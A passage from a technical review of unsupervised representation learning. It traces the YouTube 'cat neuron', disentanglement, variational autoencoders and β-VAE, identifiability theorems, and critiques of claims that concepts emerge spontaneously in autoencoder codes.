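The network had a billion adjustable weights, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores.

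To find a face unit, Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images. Of these, 13,026 were photographs of faces, and the rest came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, classified images that activated it above the threshold as faces, and kept the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. They then reported the unit with the highest accuracy. They repeated this with test sets for human bodies and cat faces, because both are common on YouTube.

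| Accuracy (%) | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit before training | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Deep autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| Deep autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9 | 69.8 | 68.3 |
| Best unit without contrast normalisation | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
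| Best unit in the full network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

The linear filters were patches cut at random from the training images and used as templates. One of them reached 74.0% on faces, so the face unit's 81.7% is better compared with that figure than with chance. The normalisation layers helped, but depth alone does not explain the unit's advantage over the filter, since the six-layer autoencoder did worse than the three-layer one on faces and bodies.

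Several checks suggest that the unit responds to faces. The 48 test images that activated it most were faces. When the researchers searched numerically for the input that would activate it most, the result looked like a face. Its response also persisted when they shifted, enlarged or turned the faces, although they tested each change on only ten faces.

The most informative check concerned the training data. Le and colleagues ran a face detector over the frames, removed every frame in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best template. The unit therefore depended on the network having seen faces, and the architecture alone could not produce it. (Removing those frames also removes many shoulders, hairstyles and living rooms, but it is hard to see how those could account for the whole drop.)

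Still, the face unit misclassified about 6,800 of the 37,000 test images. By the stricter definitions of Zhang and colleagues, it does not separate faces from everything else. The face photographs and the distractors also came from different collections, so a unit could gain some accuracy from other differences between them, such as framing. The body test was less prone to this problem because both kinds of image came from the same set of street scenes.

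After training their network without labels on ImageNet pictures as well as video frames, Le and colleagues also used it as a starting point for recognising 22,000 ImageNet categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. The same architecture with random starting weights reached 13.6%, so roughly two thirds of the improvement did not come from learning from unlabelled images.

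### What choosing the best unit does to the result

Le and colleagues trained the network without labels, but they used labeled images to choose the face unit and set its threshold. They measured the unit's accuracy on the same images.

This makes the accuracy too high, but probably not by much. With 37,000 images, chance shifts a unit's measured accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Even the highest-scoring of 100,000 equally good units would gain only about one point by chance. The untrained network's best unit, selected the same way, reached only 67.0%.

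Selection matters more for conclusions about the whole network. The experiment shows that at least one unit responds fairly selectively to faces, but the table would have been the same if the network had one such unit each for faces, bodies and cats, and thousands of units that nobody could describe. Learning what a typical unit does would require drawing units at random and trying to describe each one. As with a probe, the researchers also choose the concepts, so the procedure cannot find a unit for a concept they did not think to test.

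Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) reproduced the finding in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. They trained a very similar network, with 1.8 billion weights, on 10 million YouTube thumbnails, using three machines with graphics processors instead of a thousand ordinary ones. Their best units reached 88.2% for faces, 80.2% for upper bodies and 73.0% for cats, where guessing would give 64.7%. The best unit in an untrained network reached 64.8%, so in this case picking the best of many units contributed almost nothing by itself.

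They then trained a larger network, with 11.2 billion weights, but its best units were less selective, at 86.5% for faces, 74.5% for upper bodies and 69.4% for cats. Training all the stages together instead of one at a time lowered the loss but did not make the units more selective.

### Why a representation should separate its factors

Le and colleagues showed that training without labels can produce a unit for a nameable thing. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2013), in *Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives*, set out why one might expect or want this. An image results from the interaction of light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces. The review calls these the explanatory factors and argues that a good representation disentangles them. Because training without labels provides no direct target, the learner has to rely on general assumptions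 about the world, and the review lists ten:

- *Smoothness*: similar inputs usually call for similar outputs.
- *Multiple factors*: several factors produce the data, and what a learner discovers about one mostly holds whatever the others are doing.
- *Hierarchy*: abstract concepts can be defined in terms of less abstract ones.
- *Semi-supervised learning*: some of the factors that explain the inputs also explain the labels people care about.
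- *Shared factors*: different tasks depend on overlapping sets of factors.
- *Manifolds*: the data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input.
- *Natural clustering*: different categories occupy separate regions, with few data in between.
- *Coherence*: observations close together in time or space tend to belong to the same category.
- *Sparsity*: only a few of the possible factors matter for any one input.
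- *Simple dependencies*: at a high level, factors relate to each other in simple, typically linear ways.

The denoising autoencoder relies on the manifold assumption, and Le and colleagues' network relies on sparsity and hierarchy. The assumption of natural clustering is the most relevant to nameable concepts. The review suggests that people name certain categories because the world already falls into clusters that match them. If so, a network that finds the clusters will find many of the categories people have named.

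The philosopher López-Rubio similarly concludes, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, that object categories are intrinsic to visual data and do not depend on human knowledge. The evidence comes from networks with units for chairs, trees and other objects that nobody had labelled. However, those networks learned from images whose *scenes* people had labelled, for example as kitchens or airports. The YouTube network is a better case because it had no labels, but people still decided what to film, and they film many faces and cats.

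The review first argues for depth on the basis of reuse, in which each unit helps describe many different inputs. Ten units can distinguish ten kinds of input if each input activates exactly one of them, but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ if they can switch on and off independently. Depth extends this reuse across layers, so units for cars and bicycles can both use the output of a unit for wheels. The number of paths through a network can grow exponentially with its depth, and for some families of functions a network with too few layers needs exponentially more units. Depth also allows abstraction. A category such as "chair" covers images with very different pixels, so a unit that responds to all of them must compute a highly nonlinear function of the input.

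Bengio, Courville and Vincent distinguish disentangling from invariance. An invariant unit ignores some changes in the input, as the face unit largely ignores a face's size and position. This helps to detect a face but not to locate it. Pooling produces invariance by discarding information. For example, when it turns both $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ into 3, that number does not indicate which filter was active. A disentangled code would keep identity, size and position, but in separate parts of the code.

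A code should keep all the factors because nobody knows in advance which ones a later task will need. A system that recognises people needs identity and can ignore pose, while one that recognises actions needs the reverse, so a code that separates the two can serve both. The review cites as evidence two competitions in 2011 that tested how well representations transfer to new tasks. Representation-learning methods won both, and one of the winners used layer-by-layer training without labels.

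These successes support the claim that such codes are useful, but they provide little evidence about whether individual units match individual factors, because a code that mixes identity and pose in every unit could have done just as well. Linear probes have the same limitation. The review also acknowledges that nobody knew how to turn disentangling into a training objective. The disentanglement methods of the following years were attempts to supply one. The review adds that, with enough labelled data, pretraining without labels had recently brought little or no improvement in classification.

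### Are the units special?

A rotated code contains the same information as the original, so perhaps a random direction in a layer would look as meaningful as a single unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of a layer for image $x$. Researchers usually interpret unit $i$ by looking at the images for which $\phi(x) \cdot e_i$ is largest, where $e_i$ is the direction that picks out that unit alone. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with a random direction $v$ in place of $e_i$.

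The researchers compared the images that most strongly activated single units with the images that scored highest along random directions in the space of activations. They tested a convolutional network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, using images that neither had trained on. In the digit network, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers saw no difference in kind between the two sets and concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in its individual units.

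If that holds for autoencoders, the face unit is much less interesting, because a random mixture of units might have responded to faces just as well. But the experiment doesn't fully support its conclusion. The only measure of meaning was whether a handful of images looked alike, and the top images can look alike even when a direction mixes several concepts.

Suppose a layer has two units, and cats have the activations $(4, 0)$ and faces $(0, 3)$. The first unit gives 4 for cats and 0 for faces, while the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ gives 3.2 for cats and 1.8 for faces. The top images for both are all cats, so a viewer could not tell the two apart from those images and would label both "cats". That label implies no response to faces, which is true of the first unit but not of the mixed direction, which is more than half as active on faces as on cats.

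Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, repeated the comparison with a numerical score. They used images in which people had marked the regions belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then divided the area these shared with a concept's regions by the total area covered by either. They called a unit a detector for a concept if this score was above 0.04, and counted how many different concepts had a detector in one layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes.

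Rotating the layer's 256 units at random cut the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Rotation does not change what the network can do, because the next layer can undo it. The individual units in this network were therefore more interpretable than random directions, at least for the concepts in the collection. The threshold of 0.04 is low, so many detectors matched their concepts only roughly, but the same threshold applied to units and random directions.

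*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares the effects of removing units and random directions from a network. Removing a unit affected particular classes more selectively than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was small.

These comparisons don't settle the question for autoencoders, because the networks learned from labels. Training a classifier to sort images into categories that people chose could itself make its units respond to things people can name. Szegedy and colleagues included both a sparse autoencoder for digits and the YouTube network in their paper, but only in a separate part about tiny changes to images that cause misclassification.

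A fair test would train an autoencoder without labels and compare its units with the same number of random directions in the same layer. Le and colleagues compared their face unit with templates, untrained units and other methods, but not with random mixtures of the trained network's top-layer units. The best of 1,000 units should be compared with the best of 1,000 random directions, so that selection helps both equally. The test should use one set of labelled images to choose the best units and directions and set their thresholds, and another set to score them. The scores should use all the activations, not just the highest, and cover many concepts chosen in advance. The results should include typical units as well as the best ones.

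The choice of layer matters too. The 1989 result gives no reason to expect special units in a linear code trained only to reconstruct. Applying a nonlinear function to each unit changes this, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives this as a reason single neurons might be meaningful. For example, ReLU turns $(2, -1)$ into $(2, 0)$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about $(2.12, 0.71)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(2, -1)$ again. The result depends on the axes, so training can favour some axes over others. The language-model studies of 2026 returned to the same question about single neurons.

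Bau and colleagues came closest to such a test when they scored several networks that had learned from images or video without human labels. One was a split-brain autoencoder, which learns to predict some of an image's colour channels from the others. As a group, these networks had many units for textures but far fewer for objects than networks trained on labelled scenes. They suggest that units come to represent whatever the training task requires, and textures may be enough for filling in colours. Bau and colleagues reported the rotation test only for the network trained on labelled scenes, so their results do not show whether the texture units were any better than random directions.

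## Variational autoencoders and the limits of unsupervised recovery, 2013 to 2020

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* to fit a probabilistic model of how data arise, quickly enough for large datasets. Within a few years it had become the standard tool for seeking one unit per factor, and most methods after 2013 that tried to make disentangling a training objective built on it. By 2019, a theorem and a very large experiment had shown that the VAE gave little guarantee of finding such units.

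### A distribution over codes

A VAE assumes that each data point is generated in two steps. First, a code $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior. Then the data point $x$ is drawn from a distribution that depends on $z$. The decoder models this second distribution. Under the usual prior, the units of $z$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

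Ideally, training would maximise the probability that this model gives to the training data. That requires adding up the contributions of all possible codes, which is impractical when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling instead maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, with the help of an encoder that proposes plausible codes for each data point. For one image, training works like this:

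1. The encoder outputs two numbers for each unit, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$.
2. The procedure draws a random number $\epsilon_j$ from a standard normal distribution and sets $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$.
3. The decoder reconstructs the image from $z$.
4. Training adjusts both networks to lower the loss

$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

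Because the randomness enters through $\epsilon_j$ alone, the gradient can pass back through $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ to the encoder.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. A unit with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image adds nothing to this term, but it passes only noise to the decoder. A unit with $\mu = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ adds 2.93, and making it more precise by halving $\sigma$ adds about 0.69 more.

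This penalty prevents the code from acting as a lookup table, because noise wipes out the later decimals that would distinguish the training examples. The noise also means that nearby codes have to decode to similar images, since the decoder can't recover the exact code from before the noise was added.

### Raising the price of precision

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed one thing. They multiplied the KL term by a constant $\beta$:

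$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta \cdot \text{KL}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary VAE. With a larger $\beta$, the loss penalises precision more heavily and the code can hold less information. They hypothesised that this would make the network learn the most efficient description of the data. If independent factors had produced the data, they expected that description to give each factor its own unit. They didn't derive either claim from the loss.

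To test it, they needed images with known factors. For an earlier version of the work, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) drew a heart, an oval and a square at 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 angles. Every combination appears once, giving 737,280 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The collection later became a standard test called dSprites.

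They trained a network with ten code units and $\beta = 4$. One unit encoded the horizontal position, another the vertical position and a third the size. Two more encoded the angle, roughly as its sine and cosine. The remaining five stayed at the prior and carried no information. No unit encoded the shape, the property a person would probably name first. With $\beta = 1$, nearly every unit mixed at least two factors.

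A smaller experiment in the 2016 paper shows more clearly what "factor" means here. The images showed a blob with four arms whose lengths varied in pairs, so that arm three never grew without arm four. Two of the network's units followed the two hidden quantities that controlled the pairs, and a third acted as a switch between two halves of one quantity's range. Because the code followed these dependencies in the data, no unit represented "length of arm three", although that is an easy concept to name.

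The result also depended on how densely the images covered each factor. When the researchers thinned out the values, so that neighbouring images differed more, the network separated the factors less well. Missing combinations of values did less damage, and a network trained on about 55% of them still separated the factors in combinations it had never seen.

The photographs of celebrities had no known factors to compare with the learned units, so the 2017 paper shows how an image changes as one unit varies. With $\beta = 250$, individual units controlled the head's rotation, the hairstyle or the expression. In the ordinary VAE, turning the head also changed the expression and the apparent sex. Higher values of $\beta$ made reconstructions blurrier and removed small details from the code. If $\beta$ was too high, the code had too little room for all the factors and mixed them again.

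### Measuring disentanglement

Pictures of this kind are easy to select, so Higgins and colleagues also proposed a score. To compute it, they pick one factor, such as size, and draw many pairs of images that agree on size and differ at random in everything else. They encode each pair, take the absolute difference in each unit and average over the pairs. If one unit encodes size, its average difference will be small. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor the pairs shared, and its accuracy is the score. The classifier chose among four factors, because Higgins and colleagues left out shape.

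| Code | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 45.8 |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1 |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6 |
| First ten principal components | 84.9 |
| β-VAE, $\beta = 4$ | 99.2 |
| Network trained with some labels (DC-IGN) | 99.3 |
| The true factors | 100 |

The β-VAE did as well as a network trained with labels, but the ordinary VAE did much worse than PCA.

However, according to an appendix, the researchers got these numbers by training ten networks for each method from different random starting points, scoring each network three times, and discarding the lower half of the thirty scores. They said they did this because a few training runs had diverged. Discarding half of the scores is excessive for a few failures, and it hides how often an ordinary run scores poorly.

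The score is also lenient, since it can reach 100% even when units visibly mix two factors. Suppose two equally variable factors $a$ and $b$ drive two units, but the code is rotated by 30 degrees, so a quarter of each unit's variance comes from the wrong factor. Pairs that share $a$ then differ by $0.5$ times the change in $b$ in the first unit and by $0.87$ times that change in the second. For pairs that share $b$, the larger difference is in the first unit. The classifier can therefore identify the shared factor every time by checking which unit differs more.

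Other researchers proposed stricter measures. The mutual information gap finds the two units that carry the most information about each factor and measures how much more the first carries than the second. It would penalise the 30-degree code, and also the β-VAE for dividing the angle between two units. The second penalty is arguably unfair, since one number can't represent a full circle without a jump. Modularity instead measures whether each unit depends on only one factor, so it allows several units to represent the same factor. The two measures define a good code differently, so the choice between them affects which network appears to have succeeded.

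### Why the axes line up at all

The alignment was surprising because nothing in the objective seems to favor it. As in a linear autoencoder, the decoder can undo any rotation of the code. Rotation also leaves the code's distance from the prior unchanged, because the prior is a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, explained why a variational autoencoder learns particular axes rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. The encoder outputs one standard deviation per unit, a simplification Kingma and Welling had made for convenience, so the noise in one unit is always independent of the noise in the others. This independence breaks the rotational symmetry, because noise that is independent along one pair of axes and unequal in size is no longer independent along rotated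 axes.

Their worked example has a code of two units, $x$ and $y$, and a linear decoder with three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y).$$

Noise with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ adds an average squared error of

$$(4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\,\sigma_x^2 + 3\,\sigma_y^2 .$$

The KL term penalizes precision through $-\log \sigma_x^2 - \log \sigma_y^2$, so fixing the total penalty on precision also fixes the product of the two variances. The best division puts little noise in $x$, where it raises the error a lot, and much more in $y$. If the product is 1, the variances of $x$ and $y$ are about 0.24 and 4.1, and the error is 24.5.

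If the code is now rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder compensates, each unit has a substantial effect on the output, and the error from noise becomes $30.5\,\sigma_x^2 + 22.5\,\sigma_y^2$. With the same budget, this error can't go below 52.4. Both networks reconstruct equally well without noise, but the rotated one has more than twice the minimum error with noise, because it has no unimportant unit to put the noise in.

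The saving is greatest when the units' effects on the output are as unequal as possible, which happens when their directions in the output are perpendicular. In the example the two directions are almost perpendicular, and a small further rotation would make them exactly so and lower the error to 23.2. Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version for a nonlinear decoder, in which small changes in different units should move the image in perpendicular directions. The proof isolates the part of the loss that comes from noise and assumes that each unit is either precise or pure noise. In their experiments, the simplified KL term based on this assumption stayed within 3% of the real one for at least 90% of training.

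They also removed the shortcut to see whether the alignment would disappear. In one version of the β-VAE, they let the encoder output noise that was correlated between units. The table gives the results on dSprites. The first score is a variant of the mutual information gap, with a maximum of 1, and the second measures how far the directions are from perpendicular, where 0 is ideal.

| Network | Disentanglement | Distance from perpendicular |
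|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

With correlated noise, the β-VAE lost most of its advantage and did little better than an autoencoder without noise, which is strong evidence for the explanation. The earlier 99% also came from a more lenient score. On the stricter score in this table, a β-VAE gets only a third of the maximum on the same images.

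Because the mechanism is a local form of PCA, it fails where PCA fails, such as when two lamps are equally strong or illuminate some of the same pixels. The β-VAE does well on dSprites to the extent that moving a shape sideways, moving it up and enlarging it change the image in roughly perpendicular directions in pixel space and by different amounts.

### Why the data alone cannot settle it

So the VAE is biased toward certain axes, and on some images those axes match the true factors. Statisticians had already studied whether a better method could find the true factors whatever they are. Their field, independent component analysis (ICA), tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as the voices of two people talking at once, recorded by two microphones.

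If the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed, the sources can be recovered up to order and scale. For example, the values of two independent sources spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the second coordinate must be near 0 when the first is near its maximum. The coordinates are therefore no longer independent, which shows that the rotation is wrong.

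Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999) that independence alone does not determine the sources when the mixing can be an arbitrary nonlinear function. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version of this result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). If there are at least two independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ with a continuous distribution, then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, but every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every factor.

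The proof constructs such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. The factors now form a round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud, using a rotation that mixes every coordinate with every other. The cloud looks the same afterwards, and its coordinates are still independent.
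4. Reverse step 2, and then step 1, for each new coordinate.

For example, two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 might have the values $(0.9, 0.5)$. Step 1 leaves them unchanged, and step 2 converts them to the normal values $(1.28, 0)$. Rotating by 45 degrees gives $(0.91, 0.91)$, and converting back to the uniform scale gives $(0.82, 0.82)$. If the first factor drops to 0.1 and the second stays at 0.5, the result is $(0.18, 0.18)$, so changing one factor changes both new coordinates. Yet over all the data, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, just like the original factors. The conversion to a normal distribution is needed because rotating the uniform square directly would move its corners and reveal the rotation.

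A decoder that applies the inverse of $f$ and then the original decoder will produce the same images with the same frequencies. Two explanations, one with the factors $z$ and one with the factors $f(z)$, therefore fit the images equally well, however many images are collected. A code with one unit per factor in the first explanation mixes all the factors of the second.

The theorem proves recovery impossible only when any decoder is allowed, however contorted, whereas real networks learn some functions much more easily than others. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that a method needs built-in biases that suit the data. The VAE's bias toward perpendicular directions is one example. Sparsity is another, and later proofs about sparse autoencoders rest on assumptions of the same general kind. The theorem rules out the hope, common in this literature, that independent units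 and a good fit to the data are enough to recover the underlying factors.

### Twelve thousand networks

Locatello and colleagues tested, on an unusually large scale, whether the preferences of existing methods suit ordinary test images. They used the β-VAE and five other variants of the VAE. One of the five gradually relaxes the limit on how much the code can hold, two penalise statistical dependence between units, and two push the correlations between units towards zero. The team trained each method at six strengths, from 50 random starting points, on seven sets of images, for a total of 12,600 networks. All of them had the same architecture and ten code units. The images included dSprites, three versions of it with added colour or cluttered backgrounds, and pictures of cars, toys and simple three-dimensional scenes.

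They scored every network on six measures of disentanglement and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the method and its regularization strength. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A good run at a bad setting often scored higher than a bad run at a good one, and no method was consistently best. The share explained by the method varied widely between datasets. On one measure, it was 89% for dSprites with patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background, but only 1% for the cars.

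The 99.2% from 2017 was based on the better half of the runs. If the seed matters as much as these figures indicate, that score describes what the method can do with favorable seeds.

A user could still train fifty networks and keep the best, if there were a way to recognise it without knowing the true factors. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between disentanglement and the reconstruction error, the KL term or the full loss. They also chose settings using images with known factors and tested whether the choice carried over. When only the seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% with new images, and to 54.9% with new images and a different measure, barely better than chance. Higgins and colleagues had suggested choosing $\beta$ with the help of some labels or by looking at the images. Both methods work,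 but they rely on guidance from a person who already knows the factors.

The added penalties did what their designers intended, though not where it counted. They made the units nearly uncorrelated in codes with noise. Researchers normally use the encoder's means as the code, however, and for most methods the means became *more* correlated as the penalty grew. (One possible reason is that a unit can be almost pure noise while its tiny mean still follows another unit's.)

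The team also tested one possible practical benefit of disentangled codes, that classifiers trained on them might need fewer labelled examples. They compared accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000 and found no reliable advantage for the more disentangled codes. They warn against reading too much into this, because few of their networks had separated the factors well.

Part of the difficulty was in measuring disentanglement. Five of the six measures gave at least mildly consistent results, but modularity often differed from the rest. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

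Most of the images in the experiment were synthetic, with few and independent factors, and the researchers did not vary the architecture. Some methods might have done better at regularization strengths outside the chosen range. Still, such images ought to be the easy case. Real photographs have more factors, many of which depend on each other, and nobody has a list of them to check the results against.

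### Recovery with a second observation

The theorem applies when only separate, unlabelled data points are available. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that recovery becomes possible if each data point $x$ comes with a second observation $u$, such as a class label or the time of recording. This side information only has to change how the factors are distributed, and need not name or measure any of them.

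Suppose two factors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Their variances are 4 and 1 in Monday's recordings, and 1 and 4 in Tuesday's. A scrambled code halves the first factor, rotates the result by 45 degrees and then doubles the first coordinate. On Monday, the code's coordinates are independent and have the right variances, so someone who had only Monday's data could mistake them for the true factors. On Tuesday, the coordinates have a correlation of 0.88. Since the factors are supposed to be independent on both days, someone who also had Tuesday's data could tell that the code is wrong.

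The theorem extends this to nonlinear decoders. Its main assumptions are:

- For any given value of $u$, the factors are independent. Each follows a distribution from a broad standard class, the exponential family, with parameters that depend on $u$.
- Different combinations of factors produce different data, apart from noise.
- $u$ takes enough values, and they change the factors in sufficiently different ways. With $n$ factors and $k$ changing parameters for each, there must be at least $nk + 1$ values. Five factors whose means and variances both change need eleven.
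- The model fits the distribution of the data perfectly, which in practice would take unlimited data and successful training.

Under these conditions and some smoothness requirements, the code matches the true factors except for their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. But if the factors are normally distributed and the label $u$ changes only their means, the code may still be a rotation of the true factors. This is because the clouds of points for different values of $u$ differ only in position, not in shape, and rotating them all together keeps the coordinates independent within each cloud.

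To test this, Khemakhem and colleagues generated five factors over 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each and mixed them with a neural network. Their version of the VAE received the segment number as $u$. After matching each recovered factor to its closest true one, they found an average correlation above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and one of the variants with a dependence penalty all failed to recover the factors. Because the data were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the experiment shows that training can reach the solution when it exists. It does not show how often real data satisfy those assumptions.

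The published paper also claimed the result for discrete data, such as pixels that are either black or white. The researchers later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, although their simulations still suggest that recovery is possible for such data.

Video offers another kind of extra information. From one frame to the next most things stay as they are, and occasionally something moves. Klindt, Schott and colleagues built on this in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020). They assumed that the factors change independently of each other, and that each change is usually close to zero and sometimes large. In the simplest version, the probability of moving from the code $z$ to the code $z'$ is proportional to

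$$\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i |z'_i - z_i|\Big).$$

A scrambled code would be undetectable only if it left this sum unchanged for every pair of codes. Reordering the factors, flipping their signs and shifting them meet this condition, but mixing them does not. If the changes followed a normal distribution instead, rotations would again be undetectable. This is the 1996 argument for sparse coding, applied to changes over time instead of the code itself. A factor can now be present in every frame, as position is, as long as it rarely changes much.

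A similar idea works with pairs of examples instead of video. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) assumes that the two examples in each pair share some factors and differ in the others. Its theory requires knowing how many factors differ, but not which. In the numerical example above, changing the first factor from 0.9 to 0.1 moved both scrambled coordinates, so knowing that only one factor changed is enough to reject the scrambled code. The set of factors that change must also vary enough from pair to pair to single out each factor. If an object's size and its height in the picture always changed together, as they do when a car drives away from the camera, the pairs would give no reason to place them in separate units.

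## Claims that concepts form spontaneously in a narrow code, 2018 to 2025

Research on variational autoencoders examined whether each code unit follows one factor of the data. A weaker possibility is that inputs of the same kind gather in one region of the code, whatever the individual units measure. In *Spontaneous Concept Learning with Deep Autoencoder* (2018), Dolgikh claimed that this happens without labels when a deep autoencoder has a very narrow code, and that the regions correspond to categories people already use. The face unit that emerged from unlabelled video partly inspired the work. The claim is fairly easy to check because the paper includes comparisons with PCA and measurements from different stages of training.

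### Clusters of internet sessions

Each input describes one internet session, such as a voice call or a file download, with 22 statistics. Eight describe packet sizes, eight describe the time between packets, and six are general, such as the duration and the number of packets. One dataset contains about 50,000 sessions from a university laboratory, labelled as voice, web or other. The other contains about 240,000 sessions, mostly unlabelled, from more than 4,000 applications on a live network in New Zealand.

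A typical network had hidden layers of 50, 5 and 50 units, so its code was five numbers, while others had a code of three. Dolgikh trained the networks without labels to reduce the squared reconstruction error, then ran a clustering algorithm called mean shift on the codes. Mean shift places windows over the points, repeatedly moves each window to the average of the points inside it, and counts the places where windows stop. It doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, but the count depends on the width of the window, which the paper does not report.

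Mean shift found 12 or 13 clusters in the codes of the labelled dataset and 13 to 17 in the codes of the live dataset. After PCA, it found 10 and 12 respectively. None of these counts is close to the number of known categories, which is three in the labelled dataset and thousands in the live one.

Dolgikh plots the codes of a few applications in colour against a grey background of other sessions, but does not tabulate which labels fall into which cluster. Each application occupies its own region, and the same is true of messaging programs, video games and file-sharing programs. As with the coloured maps of digits from 2006, the grouping a viewer sees depends on the colours. The regions also have a simpler explanation. A program that always sends packets of similar sizes at similar intervals has similar statistics every time, so its sessions are already close together in the 22 numbers, and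 any smooth encoder will keep them close. To credit the autoencoder, one would need the same plot for the raw statistics or for PCA, and the paper has neither for these applications.

### What the accuracy figures support

Dolgikh labelled a small number of sessions and classified new ones by the labels of their nearest neighbours in the code. Dolgikh's main argument is that if the clusters were unrelated to the categories, classification using the code should be no more accurate than with PCA, and accuracy should not rise while the autoencoder trains without labels.

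| Labelled sessions | Total accuracy, autoencoder (%) | Total accuracy, PCA (%) | False positives, autoencoder (%) | False positives, PCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The autoencoder's total accuracy is 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points higher than PCA's, though PCA has slightly fewer false positives with 100 labels. So PCA, a linear method from the early twentieth century, retains almost all the information about the categories. Dolgikh acknowledges that the networks do not significantly outperform PCA on average, but points to individual networks that did well with only 30 labels, two of which reached total accuracies of 85.6% and 87.7%. However, choosing networks after seeing their results favours the autoencoder, and the paper gives no figure for PCA with 30 labels.

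The measurements during training are a little more favourable. Accuracy rose in every run, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, so training without labels makes the categories easier to read from the code. In one run, it was 86.5% at epoch 0 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), 90.8% at epoch 20 and 91.2% at epoch 100. Always giving the same answer would be right about 38% of the time, so roughly nine tenths of that run's final advantage over guessing was already present at the first measurement. It is unclear whether epoch 0 means before training or after one pass through the data. Either way, most of the accuracy did not depend on the long training that Dolgikh credits with producing the clusters.

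In another run, with a code of three numbers, the visible clusters increased from 5 at epoch 0 to 8 at epoch 20 and 13 at epoch 100. Most of the new clusters appeared after epoch 20, when accuracy in the first run had nearly levelled off. This suggests, but only tentatively because the two networks had codes of different widths, that the clusters were not what made the categories readable.

### Why a shrinking code proves little

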